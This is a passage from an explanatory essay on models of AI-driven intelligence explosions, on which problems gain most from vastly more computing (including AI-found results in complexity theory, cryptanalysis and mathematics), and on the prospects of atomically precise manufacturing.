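Chip technology here means research and design, not factory construction. Past progress suggests an r of about 5, or about 3 if human thinking makes up 60 percent of the inputs. Forethought then roughly doubles this, because better chips let companies run more AI researchers and train more capable ones. It cuts the result to about 4 because the easiest ideas are found first, and cuts it further because many experts think current chips are approaching their physical limits. With so many adjustments, the 4 is imprecise, but it would have to be about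 four times too high for r to fall below 1.

Chip production gets the highest odds of accelerating because, if robots can build robots and chip factories, twice as many robots can build twice as many, which already gives an r of 1. Any improvement in the robots raises r, while scarce raw materials lower it. This loop also depends the most on slow physical construction.

The same reasoning applies to nanofactories, although Forethought doesn't discuss them. Nanofactories that make nanofactories would have a loop strength of about 1 from copying alone, as long as materials, energy and waste heat didn't limit them. Copying alone gives exponential growth at a constant rate, even if that rate is high. But with the loop already at 1, a small contribution from automated research would make growth accelerate, so atomically precise manufacturing might contribute much more than the 0.4 in the illustrative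 matrix.

Forethought adds up the r values of the three loops. This works because all three feed one pool of AI labour, which then works on all three tasks. The illustrative trio gets 1.1 instead of 1.2 because the links between its technologies are slightly weaker than the effects within each one. Forethought puts the odds of acceleration at about 75 percent for software and chip technology together, and about 90 percent when chip production is included. The loops could fail for a shared reason, so it doesn't simply multiply their odds of failure. For example, all of them would weaken if extra intelligence turned out not to help research much.

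Forethought labels this a rough research note. Its percentages are judgements that assume full automation and leave out regulation and other human obstacles. They aren't independent support for the network paper, because the note draws on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, who co-wrote that paper.

Cunningham, Halperin and their colleagues estimate how strong the AI loop is now, while people still do much of the work. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, and that doubling research effort roughly doubles efficiency. For the loop to reach strength one, a gain of 4.5 points would therefore have to roughly double research effort, an increase of 15 percent per point. Based on engineers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up, they estimate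 that the increase since early 2025 has been roughly 9 percent per point.

Nine percent per point corresponds to a loop strength of about 0.56. This is an average over a period in which AI tools improved enormously, and the authors think the return is rising. But the estimate could be too high, since they suspect the engineers overestimated their gains. Either way, full automation accounts for much of the difference between their figure and the more optimistic ones.

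### Testing the six-year result

A rough calculation shows how much Davidson and colleagues' result depends on full automation. It simplifies their network to two sectors, software and chip technology, with one pool of AI labour whose size depends on both. A sector in which AI does a fraction s of the research adds s times r to the total. Forethought's value of r for chips is 4, so if AI does all of the software research and 5 percent of the chip research, the total is the r for software plus 0.2.

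So with only 5 percent automation, software needs an r above 0.8 instead of above 1, which explains why the authors' second number can be so small. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of the return to software research. Their central values run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. All are above 0.8, but several of the ranges around them extend down to about 0.5.

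If AI does only half of the software research, and r for software is 1.2, the total falls from 1.4 to 0.8 and growth no longer accelerates. The result therefore depends heavily on AI doing all of the software research. If it does, removing the 5 percent elsewhere would lower the total only to 1.2, which is still above the threshold.

How soon the singularity comes is a separate matter. In the one-technology equation, the time left until the singularity is 1 divided by both the current growth rate and λ − β. A common estimate has the efficiency of AI software tripling every year. If λ is 0.6, again only as an illustration, the results are:

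| Loop strength | Time to singularity |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | 32 years |
| 1.2 | 9 years |
| 1.5 | 4.5 years |

A date within six years requires either a loop strength well above one or automation that sharply speeds up research at the start. If automation immediately tripled the growth rate, the nine years would become three. Even if we are confident that the loop strength exceeds one, and so that growth will accelerate, we should be much less confident in a date within six years.

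The predicted growth also depends partly on using a continuous equation, which assumes that every improvement helps research immediately. Real improvements must first go through testing, training and installation, and these delays matter most where the equation predicts the most dramatic growth.

### Delay

The idea of a threshold at one is older than these models. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated this as a question about returns on reinvestment and compared it with the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago. The reactor's behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. When k was below one, the neutron count levelled off, but at 1.0006 it doubled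 every two minutes until the physicists shut the reactor down.

The neutron count rose so slowly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, after further decay of the fission products. Without these late neutrons, the chain reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, more than a thousand times faster. The size of the return was the same in both cases, so the difference in speed came only from the delay.

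(The comparison has one trap. In a reactor, k counts neutrons, so a value above one gives steady exponential growth. Loop strength counts doublings, so a value above one gives accelerating growth.)

Ord shows that a feedback loop cannot produce a singularity if each trip round it takes at least some fixed time. Only finitely many trips can happen before any given date, however much each one adds. Ord contrasts this with a toy model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In that model, computers double in speed in two years, and the faster machines need only one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, but only because the time per doubling shrinks towards zero.

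Growth can still accelerate without a singularity. Suppose each round of the illustrative trio takes a year, with one doubling in the first year, 1.1 in the next and 1.21 in the one after. Ten years on, the rate is 2.6 doublings a year. Growth is then very fast and still accelerating, but it never becomes infinite.

Ord thinks a real AI explosion would more plausibly pass through phases. Automation first shortens each trip around the feedback loop, so growth accelerates. Once the trips reach a minimum length, growth may settle at a new, faster exponential rate. Later it levels off as the technology nears its limits. On this view, "a singularity within six years" is better read as a few years of accelerating growth, after which the equation no longer applies. The technology could still improve by many powers of ten in the meantime.

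### Burtsev's reproduction number

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes both delay and limits in one model. For growth to accelerate, the ratio χa/σ must exceed one. This ratio is a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for how many people each infected person infects. Here a is the extra research productivity that a gain in AI capability could bring, χ (chi) is the fraction of that extra productivity that reaches the next system, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder.

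If χ is 1, meaning everything gets through, this is the same ratio as λ/β, with a replacing λ and σ replacing β. If a is 0.9 and σ is 0.5, the number is 1.8 when every useful result gets into the next system, but only 0.9 when half of the potential gain is lost because people can't review the results fast enough or experiments fail. A laboratory could therefore cross the threshold by improving its testing and review, even if its AI got no smarter.

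More money or more chips do not by themselves move the threshold in the basic model, because they speed up progress and the onset of diminishing returns equally. So rapid progress is poor evidence that a loop's reproduction number is above one, and the number can pass one before anyone notices a change of pace. Burtsev also finds that, however much research a laboratory does, a small lead can grow by at most a factor equal to the reproduction number during each delay. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of half a year, the lead can grow by at most 50 percent every six months.

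The value of σ rises as a technology approaches the limit of its present methods. Eventually σ outweighs any finite gain, the number falls below one again, and acceleration ends. A new method can raise the limit and start another period of acceleration.

Burtsev runs several scenarios with two milestones, which stand for AI at roughly human level and AI far beyond it. Without feedback, the first takes 24 years and the second 96. Weak feedback, which always stays below the threshold of one, still shortens these times to about 21 and 74 years. With the strongest feedback, the milestones arrive after 4.5 and just under 5 years. Nobody has measured the main parameters, so these scenarios are only demonstrations.

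The model also has a network version, whose matrix is built like the one above but has rows for laboratories or countries instead of technologies. In one scenario, three laboratories that share their results freely pass the threshold together, although each is below it alone. Although their effort is 20 percent below the reference level, they get from the first milestone to the second faster than the rivals in the other two scenarios, which share less. As with the illustrative trio, links between the parts can matter more than the strength of any part.

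### When one input can't replace another

The calculations so far all assume that enough machines can make up for a shortage of any other input. Critics of rapid-growth predictions find this assumption the least believable. If research needs ten steps and machines do nine of them instantly, the tenth still takes as long as before. Economists call this poor substitution, meaning that a large amount of one input can't replace much of another, so the scarce input becomes the bottleneck.

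Tadepalli models AI research as a set of many tasks, a share of which AI can do while people must do the rest. The elasticity of substitution measures how well doing more of one task makes up for doing less of another. If it is zero, research needs the tasks in fixed proportions. If it is below one, total research output has a ceiling for any given share of automated tasks, even with unlimited computing power.

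At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling on research output equals the output of the human researchers alone divided by the square of the share of tasks that only people can do. With half of the tasks automated, unlimited computing power gives at most 4 times as much research. The ceiling rises to 100 times with 90 percent automated and 10,000 times with 99 percent. In the strictest case, with fixed proportions, the ceilings are only 2, 10 and 100 times.

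Such a ceiling stops acceleration if the automated share of tasks stays fixed. Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if further tasks are automated fast enough. Their reasoning is sound, because each newly automated task frees people to work on the remaining ones and raises the ceiling. But it is uncertain whether automation will advance that fast, since the last tasks may be the hardest to automate.

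Tadepalli tries to check this against data and finds that acceleration without extra hardware or people requires two conditions to be met together. The share of tasks that only people can do must shrink fast enough, and AI must become efficient enough to supply ever more labour from the same computers. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck. If AI takes on more tasks without becoming more efficient, a fixed stock of computers is spread across more work and each task gets less computing power.

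Each condition requires a loop strength above one. The central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. The uncertainty is large, and both conditions hold in 49 percent of 200,000 simulated combinations of the inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because it reflects the ranges chosen for the inputs. A more solid finding is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the combinations. Better measurements of efficiency alone would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

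This supports the authors' reply fairly well, since automation seems to be spreading to new tasks quickly enough. But the estimate for the range of tasks is uncertain, because it assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length, measured by how long the task takes a person, and that the lengths of real research tasks follow the same pattern as those of 96 test tasks, mostly in software. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the length that AI can handle automates about 60 percent of the remaining work. If some short tasks are hard to automate for other reasons, such as requiring judgement that nobody knows how to test, the human share will shrink more slowly.

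The model also leaves out two possible bottlenecks, computing power for experiments and computing power for training new systems. A thousand automated researchers sharing one cluster of machines may spend most of their time waiting to use it. Cunningham and colleagues note that attempts to measure how well extra researchers can replace extra experiments have been inconclusive. They expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves whatever it is good at and then stalls. For example, if two processes each use half of the computing power in training, making one of them infinitely efficient only halves the total computing power needed.

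Both conditions take the stock of computers as fixed, but a nanofactory could expand it by making computers very cheap. This would supply more AI labour even if software efficiency stopped improving, which would ease the condition that currently looks harder to meet. It would also let researchers run far more experiments on computers. It would not directly help with tasks that only people can do. If people still did half of the research, output would remain capped at 4 times the human output, or 2 times in the strictest case, even with unlimited computers.

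## Which problems benefit most from brute-force search?

A billion times more computing power, perhaps from computers built by nanofactories, would speed up some research enormously and other research hardly at all. It would help most when the number of candidate solutions grows slowly with the size of the problem, a computer can check each one, and a partly successful candidate shows where to look next.

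### What a billionfold increase buys

In some problems, each extra choice multiplies the number of candidates. One more bit in an encryption key doubles the number of possible keys. A billion is about 2^30, so a billionfold increase in computing allows for 30 more bits, or 30 more yes-or-no choices of any kind. A protein designer can pick from 20 amino acids at each position in the chain, so the same increase allows for only about seven more positions.

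In other problems the work grows as a power of the size, which is much slower than exponential growth. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates forward in short time steps. Halving the time step and the size of the boxes in all three directions takes 2^4, or 16, times as much work. A billionfold increase in computing power therefore allows a grid about 178 times finer in each direction.

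| Problem | How the work grows | What a billionfold increase buys |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an encryption key | Doubles with each bit | 30 more bits |
| Choosing a protein's amino acids freely | Multiplies by 20 with each position | About 7 more positions |
| Forecasting weather on a grid in space and time | Fourth power of the resolution | A grid about 178 times finer |
| Calculating a molecule's energy very accurately | Seventh power of the molecule's size | Molecules about 19 times larger |
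| Calculating it with density functional theory | Third power of the number of atoms | 1,000 times as many atoms |

A billionfold increase in computing power would help weather forecasting and chemistry more than searches through every possible cipher key or protein sequence. The machine that broke the US government's cipher in 1998 took 56 hours to find a 56-bit key. With a billion times the computing power and the same luck, it could find an 86-bit key in that time, but a 128-bit key, a common length today, would still take about 28 billion years. A small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^130 possible sequences, still far too many to try. With the same increase, a weather forecaster who now divides the atmosphere into boxes 9 kilometres wide could use boxes about 50 metres wide, and a chemist whose most accurate method stops at 20 atoms could handle nearly 400.

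### Checks and clues

More candidates are useful only if something can pick out the good ones, and the rarer the good ones are, the more reliable the check has to be. Suppose one candidate in a million works, and the check wrongly passes one bad candidate in a thousand. A billion candidates would include 1,000 that work. The check would pass those 1,000, but it would also pass about a million that don't work.

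Feedback on partial success can matter even more than computing power. A lock with 30 switches, each either up or down, has about a billion possible settings, and someone who can tell only whether the lock opens may have to try them all. If a light shows how many switches are right, flipping them one at a time solves it in about 30 tries. The light speeds up the search about as much as a 36-millionfold increase in computing power would.

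In practice, partial success is seldom a reliable clue to how close a search is to a solution. A program that passes nine tests out of ten may be nearly right, or it may handle only the easy cases and need a different design to pass the tenth.

These properties sort problems into five rough classes:

| Class | Automatic check | Does partial success guide the next try? | What limits the search |
|---|---|---|---|
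| Finite puzzles and proofs by exhaustion | Exact | Sometimes | The number of cases |
| Code and formal proofs | Exact for proofs, incomplete for most code | Often | Finding promising candidates |
| Designs that can be simulated | As good as the simulation | Usually | Errors in the simulation |
| Designs that need physical tests | None until somebody builds one | Usually, but slowly | Time, equipment and materials |
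| Goals nobody can score | None | Only through human judgement | Deciding what counts as better |

### Puzzles and proofs by exhaustion

In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Its length was easy to add up, but proving that no shorter trip existed was far harder. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, researchers had shown by June that any shorter trip would save less than a hundredth of one percent. They closed that gap in May 2004. The whole computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one processor.

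With a billion times more computing, those 85 years would shrink to less than three seconds. Any finite problem that people can already just about solve could be solved a billion times faster. The extra computing helps much less with larger problems of the same kind. Each place added to the Swedish trip multiplies the number of routes by about 25,000, so somebody who tried every route could add only two places with a billion times more computing.

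The number of possible routes has about 99,000 digits, so the researchers did not check each one. They used mathematical bounds to rule out enormous numbers of routes together. In most successful proofs by exhaustion, people similarly first find an argument that reduces the problem to a manageable number of cases, and then a computer checks them all.

### Code and formal proofs

A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. This makes mathematics unusually well suited to large searches. A wrong proof only wastes some computing time, and the next attempt can reuse any lemma that passes the check. Code is slightly less suited because its tests usually cover only some of the inputs.

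The simplest way to use such a check is repeated sampling, in which a language model attempts the same problem many times. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues gave a model real software bugs to fix. It fixed 15.9 percent of them with one attempt each, and 56 percent with at least one of 250 attempts. Over a wide range, the share rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so each similar gain needed several times as many attempts as the last. Without an automatic check, the researchers had to choose answers by majority vote or a second model's scores, and the benefit levelled off after a few hundred attempts.

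Evolutionary program search also uses partial success, by changing the best programs found so far. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and its earlier FunSearch both work this way. FunSearch used millions of samples from a language model, but the company reported in 2025 that thousands were enough for AlphaEvolve. This suggests that better proposals can reduce the number of samples needed by roughly a thousandfold, although the comparison isn't a clean experiment because the two systems differ in other ways.

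Trying many ideas can achieve little on its own, as a case from the AI company Anthropic shows. An employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of its model Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a then-unsolved problem about prime numbers. Claude tried 650 ideas without success. On a second attempt, it coordinated about 60 subagents (copies given separate tasks) for a day and a half. They explored ideas in much more depth, running hundreds of short programs and thousands of numerical checks, and improved a lower bound related to the problem. The checks could reject a wrong idea with little computation, but they couldn't prove a right one.

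Success stories like this overstate how well search works in general. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a 2026 blog post on computational complexity, points out that for every AI proof there are hundreds of problems on which AI has made no progress. AI has since solved much harder problems, but a fair estimate of the return on computing still has to include the failures.

### Simulated designs

A simulation can score candidate designs for chips, antennas and molecules, and small changes to a design usually change its score only slightly. A search can therefore improve a design step by step. But it may pick designs that score well only because of errors in the simulation.

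Errors in a simulation's scores become more misleading as the search grows. Suppose all the candidates are equally good, but their scores contain random errors that follow a bell curve. The best score among 1,000 candidates will typically be about three standard deviations too high, and the best among a billion will be about six too high. Somebody who trusted the scores would think the larger search had found a much better design.

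Spending some of the extra computing on more accurate simulation reduces the problem. With a billion times more computing, an engineer could screen designs with a crude method and recheck the best thousand with a more accurate one. But a simulation can also be wrong because people don't know the relevant facts, such as how often a molecular tool picks up a stray atom, and more precise calculation won't reveal them.

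### Physical tests and goals nobody can score

If a new catalyst needs nine days of computing and one day in the laboratory, unlimited computing makes the work only ten times faster, because the laboratory day remains. Better predictions can also reduce the number of laboratory tests, which may save more time than faster calculation. Robots can run more tests at once, but each test still needs materials and enough time for the reaction.

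Computing can reduce the number of expensive tests a problem requires, as it has in oil drilling. Three-dimensional seismic models use echoes from underground rock to predict where oil lies. According to Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, about 70 percent of wells succeed with these models, compared with 30 to 35 percent without. A company that needed about three wells per success now needs about 1.4. An onshore well costs roughly $5 million to $8 million, so the saving easily pays for a lot of computing, but the company still has to drill.

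Some goals have no agreed test, such as a fair constitution or a good novel. A computer could produce a billion drafts of either, but one person reading a draft a minute for eight hours every day would need about 5,700 years to read them all. A language model could read them much faster, but the search would then find whatever that model scored highly, which might not be what people wanted. More computing helps with these goals only indirectly, by helping people state the goal better or by improving how drafts are judged.

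### Five records of computing and performance

Thompson and colleagues measured how much added computing had improved performance in five fields. They collected records of performance and computing use, then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing. The slope gives the performance gain from each tenfold increase in computing.

| Field | Data points | Gain from 10 times more computing | Variation that computing explains |
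|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 | About a third of a degree Fahrenheit less error | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Oil exploration at BP | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

The chess data run from a 1957 program to one from 2019. The Go analysis starts in 1990 because few earlier programs had usable records. The weather analysis compares the US weather agency's temperature errors with the power of its computers. For protein folding, the amount of computing could be extracted from only five of the roughly 200 prediction-contest papers reviewed. The oil figures cover exploratory offshore wells.

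In all five fields, steady gains needed exponentially more computing. Three-day temperature forecasts were off by an average of 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 and 3.0 degrees in 2017, while the agency's computing power grew by about 48 percent a year. At that pace, a billionfold increase takes about 53 years. If it arrived all at once, the fitted line would predict a further drop of about 3 degrees, leaving no error. The gains must slow before that point, because forecasters never know the exact state of today's atmosphere, and small differences in it grow.

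How large the gain looks also depends on the unit of measurement. Elo ratings are logarithmic, and a lead of 242 points means roughly four-to-one odds of winning. So in chess, ten times more computing roughly quadruples the odds against the same opponent, which sounds less disappointing than a linear gain from an exponential increase. This doesn't apply to the weather result, which is measured in degrees, a linear unit.

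The percentages in the last column may overstate computing's contribution. Both computing and algorithms improved over these decades, and a regression on computing alone credits it with any algorithmic progress that happened at the same time. The paper reports that a modern chess program running on a single 1994 desktop processor would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue needed special hardware that examined 200 million positions a second to beat him. This is hard to reconcile with algorithms and everything else contributing only 12 percent. The paper argues that computing does cause the improvement, because weather agencies and others test the benefit before paying for larger machines. That supports a causal effect but doesn't establish its size.

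The oil estimate is the weakest. It combines a 43-point gain per tenfold increase in computing with a 14-point loss each year as companies use up the easier sites. BP's computing grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which would imply a gain of 228 points and a loss of 294 on a scale that only runs from 0 to 100. The estimate also excludes three other companies because they had too few data points or their data looked unreliable. I therefore trust the direction of this result much more than its size.

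### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

Brute-force search also takes less computation with a better algorithm. The standard test case is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions. Each condition can be met in any of three ways, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Scheduling, circuit checking and many other problems can be translated into 3-SAT.

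Trying every setting of n variables takes 2^n steps, so a billionfold increase in computing makes it possible to handle only about 30 more variables. Before October 2026, the fastest method with a proven guarantee took about 1.307^n steps, so the same increase added about 77. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, held that better methods could lower the base, but never below some fixed number greater than 1.

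OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis on 26 October 2026, both using algorithms that AI models had found. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) wrote about the refutation on their complexity blog two days later. It came with a machine-checked proof in Lean, and other researchers soon posted simpler proofs. In Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, the exponent of the running time grows more slowly than n. Aaronson (2026) gave the number of steps as roughly exp(n/√(log n)).

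That square root of a logarithm grows extremely slowly. To double the saving, log n has to quadruple, which means raising n to the fourth power. A saving that appeared at a thousand variables would double only at a trillion.

Anthropic's algorithm turns the problem into a network of linked tables and works through it in rounds. Each round squares the number of tables the method can handle and reduces the exponent for each bit of linking information by a factor of √2. Ten rounds reduce the exponent 32-fold, but squaring ten times gives 2^1024 tables, even starting from only two.

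In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated the algorithm's crossover points, the problem sizes above which it would beat the best older methods. For problems with as many conditions as variables, the proven bound is better only above about 2^33858 conditions. Majdoddin's improvements lowered this to about 2^420, but nobody could write down a problem that large, since the observable universe contains only roughly 2^266 atoms. For 3-SAT in general, the estimated crossover is still about 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables. OpenAI's algorithm has larger crossover points than Anthropic's.

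Better constants won't make these algorithms practical. Majdoddin proved that a broad class of algorithms, including Anthropic's, can't give an advantage on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, so a practical method would need a different idea. Neither company meant its algorithm to be run, so for now engineers will keep using existing solvers. These often do well on highly structured industrial problems, even though their worst cases take exponential time.

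The result has changed complexity theory more than practice, and even the change to theory is smaller than it first looked. Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that hundreds of other problems were hard. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. For 3-SAT, this assumption rules out any algorithm that takes about 2^(n^c) steps for a fixed c below one, such as 0.99. The new algorithms don't violate it, and many of the old results survive under it with slightly smaller exponents.

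Breaking the Satisfiability Hypothesis as well could matter much more. With an algorithm that took 2^√n steps, a billionfold increase in computing would raise the number of variables somebody could handle from 2,500 to 6,400, a gain of 3,900 instead of 77.

*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) shows that an ordinary computer can imitate any nondeterministic Turing machine with the same kind of saving as for 3-SAT. A nondeterministic Turing machine is an imaginary computer that guesses a correct answer, if there is one, and then checks it. The theoretical gain therefore applies to every problem with an automatic check, but it still involves the square root of a logarithm.

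Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis, says in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that the result could make computing much more efficient in many settings. Impagliazzo expects it to affect almost no one immediately. Majdoddin's figures support Impagliazzo's view for these algorithms, but they can't rule out a better algorithm. Fast algorithms don't have to search at all. The post on P versus NP illustrates this with an imaginary method for finding groups of mutual friends in a network, which would compute some numbers from the whole network and look for a pattern in them.

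### Large searches and better guesses

In September 2026 OpenAI used AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort began on 1 September with an unreleased model, and Live Science reported that about 10,000 agents found a proof in 88 hours. The proof shows that a fluid under a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, this was the second of the seven Millennium Prize problems to be solved.

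Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours add up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. The problem suited this approach because a computer could check the finished proof, so people didn't have to judge thousands of long and possibly wrong arguments. But the search wasn't brute force in the strict sense, since each agent used extensive mathematical knowledge to decide what to try.

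The dispute over credit also affects how impressive the search looks. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If a hint about the method did reach OpenAI, the agents had far fewer possibilities to search than 880,000 agent-hours suggests. If not, the run is stronger evidence that many agents and a reliable check can solve a very hard problem.

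The seeds behind NIST's elliptic curves are close to the opposite case. NIST, the US standards agency, published the curves in 2000, and they now help secure much of the web. Valsorda explains that some of their parameters came from putting arbitrary numbers, called seeds, through a scrambling function. The National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without explaining them, and some people suspected a hidden weakness.

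*Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023) recounts that Jerry Solinas of the NSA was said to have made the seeds from a phrase and then forgotten it. Valsorda offered a bounty, and people tried large numbers of possible phrases. A computer could check each guess perfectly by hashing it and comparing the result with the seeds. But close guesses couldn't guide the search, because a phrase with one wrong letter gives a completely different number.

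In October 2026 Anthropic announced that a Claude model had traced the seeds, in under half an hour, to an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. A seed has 160 bits, so there are about 10^48 possible seeds. But if the clock counted whole seconds, it would give only about 32 million starting points per year, which a laptop can try quickly. With a billion times more computing, people could have tested a billion times more phrases and still not found the source, because the seeds did not come from a phrase.

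A better idea can also shrink a search that starts in the right place. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The attack uses a symmetry that earlier attacks did not. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the estimated work of recovering a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38 for the smallest version, a factor of 67 million. For the middle version it fell from 2^150 to 2^108, a factor of about four trillion. The idea helped far more there than a billionfold increase in computing would have, yet the middle version remains impractical to attack. Even with both the idea and the billionfold increase, the work would equal 2^78 of today's operations.

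AI models found both of these ideas, and training and running those models took a great deal of computing. So more computing can also shrink searches indirectly, by producing systems that make better guesses. Where the number of candidates multiplies with each choice, this is probably more important than being able to test more candidates.

### Could enough computing find intelligence by search?

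Some people have hoped that with enough computing power, programmers could find machine intelligence by search, without understanding how minds work. In the purest version, a computer would try every possible program, starting with the shortest, until one passed a test of intelligence. In 1973, Leonid Levin described a general search of this kind that eventually finds any program a computer can recognise as correct.

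Each extra bit of program length doubles the number of programs to search, so a billionfold increase in computing extends the search by only 30 bits, or less than four characters of ordinary text. This version of brute-force search would take hopelessly long unless a very short program for intelligence exists.

Evolution gives a better reason for optimism, since it produced human brains without understanding anything. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom estimated that repeating the evolution of nervous systems in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. A large supercomputer today does about 10^18. A machine a billion times faster would do 10^27, so it would take 10,000 of them to reach the bottom of the range and 10^17 to reach the top.

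Those figures could be too high, because a programmer could select directly for intelligence, which evolution did not do. They could also be too low, because they cover the nervous systems but not the bodies and surroundings in which animals had to survive, and a poor imitation of those might not select for intelligence at all. Only intelligent creatures can ask how they evolved, so they will find that evolution succeeded on their planet even if it failed on a trillion similar ones. Because of this selection effect, our existence is weak evidence of how many attempts a search would need.

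Smaller searches have had some success. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Real and colleagues at Google evolved programs from basic mathematical operations. The search rediscovered small neural networks and the standard way to train them. That is impressive given the starting point, but the researchers supplied simple tasks with automatic scores, and the methods it found were decades old.

Companies do use search to build AI. Training a neural network means looking for good values for billions of numbers, and nobody understands in detail what most of those numbers do. To that extent the optimists were right. But training depends heavily on partial success. After each batch of examples, the computer calculates which way to change each number to improve the predictions slightly. If a network had a billion numbers and each were only a yes-or-no choice, blind search would have to cover 2^1,000,000,000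 candidates, and a billionfold increase in computing would settle only 30 of the billion choices.

More computing probably makes it easier to build AI with less insight, as long as people have a training method that uses partial success and a score worth improving. Accuracy at predicting the next word has been a surprisingly good score, and automatic checks on code and mathematics have provided others. Some abilities take much longer to score, such as choosing a research question that will still look worthwhile in ten years, because people must wait ten years to judge the choice.

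## How close is atomically precise manufacturing, and how much computing could it supply?

Researchers can now place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on a silicon surface, one pair at a time, at a few degrees above absolute zero. Each tool in a nanofactory would have to do this tens of millions of times faster and with far fewer mistakes. If somebody built a nanofactory, the computers it made might do anywhere from a thousand to tens of millions of times more work per unit of energy than the best chips of 2026. The figure depends mostly on whether those computers can work without erasing information.

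### The targets in *Nanosystems*

Drexler made his technical case in *Nanosystems*, a 1992 textbook that grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT. It calculates what molecular machinery could do if somebody had the tools to build it, and leaves the question of how to get those tools to the last two chapters. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that looked into the subject in 2015, lists his targets. The main ones are:

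| Capability | Target |
|---|---|
| Positioning reactive molecules | Within about 0.1 nanometre |
| Speed of each device | More than a million operations a second |
| Assembling a one-kilogram object | Under 10,000 seconds, or 2 hours 47 minutes |
| Doubling the stock of production equipment | Under 10,000 seconds |
| Logic gates | Switch in 0.1 billionths of a second, using less than 10^-21 joules |
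| Computers | 10^16 instructions a second per watt |
| Cooling | 100 kilowatts from a cubic centimetre |

A tenth of a nanometre is shorter than the bond between two carbon atoms, so a tool that accurate could react with a chosen atom.

The kilogram target requires about 2.5 × 10^15 devices. This assumes that each device works a million times a second and adds two atoms per operation, and that the roughly 5 × 10^25 atoms in a kilogram of carbon must be placed in 10,000 seconds. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* points out that a single device would take more than a billion years to make one gram. No ordinary factory could make that many devices, so the proposal depends on production equipment that makes more production equipment. Going from one device to 2.5 × 10^15 takes about 51 doublings, or about six days if each doubling takes 10,000 seconds.

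### How mechanosynthesis works

In mechanosynthesis, a machine pushes each reactive fragment into place, whereas in a flask, molecules collide at random and a chemist chooses conditions under which most of the collisions give the right product. Releasing a fragment is harder than placing it, because the only firm way to hold an atom is to bond it to the tool. When the tool pulls back, either that bond or the bond to the workpiece must break, and the designer has to make sure it is the bond to the tool.

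An ordinary scanning probe microscope has a metal tip, and nobody knows exactly how the atoms at its end are arranged. Cowie and colleagues, who work for CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, solved this problem by turning the setup upside down. They scattered tall, identical molecules over one flat piece of silicon and lowered another towards them. Each upright molecule serves as a tip, pointing up at the second piece, which is the surface they build on. The molecule is a small cage of atoms on three legs, with a germanium atom on top that holds two carbon atoms under a protective cap of iodine.

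Placing one pair of carbon atoms takes four steps:

1. Voltage pulses knock two hydrogen atoms off the building surface, leaving two reactive silicon atoms.
2. Another voltage removes the iodine cap, well away from the building site.
3. With the voltage off, the surfaces approach in steps of 0.05 nanometres, and the researchers take an image after each step.
4. Once a carbon atom has bonded to the silicon, the surfaces separate. The bond to the germanium breaks, and the pair bends over and bonds to the second silicon atom.

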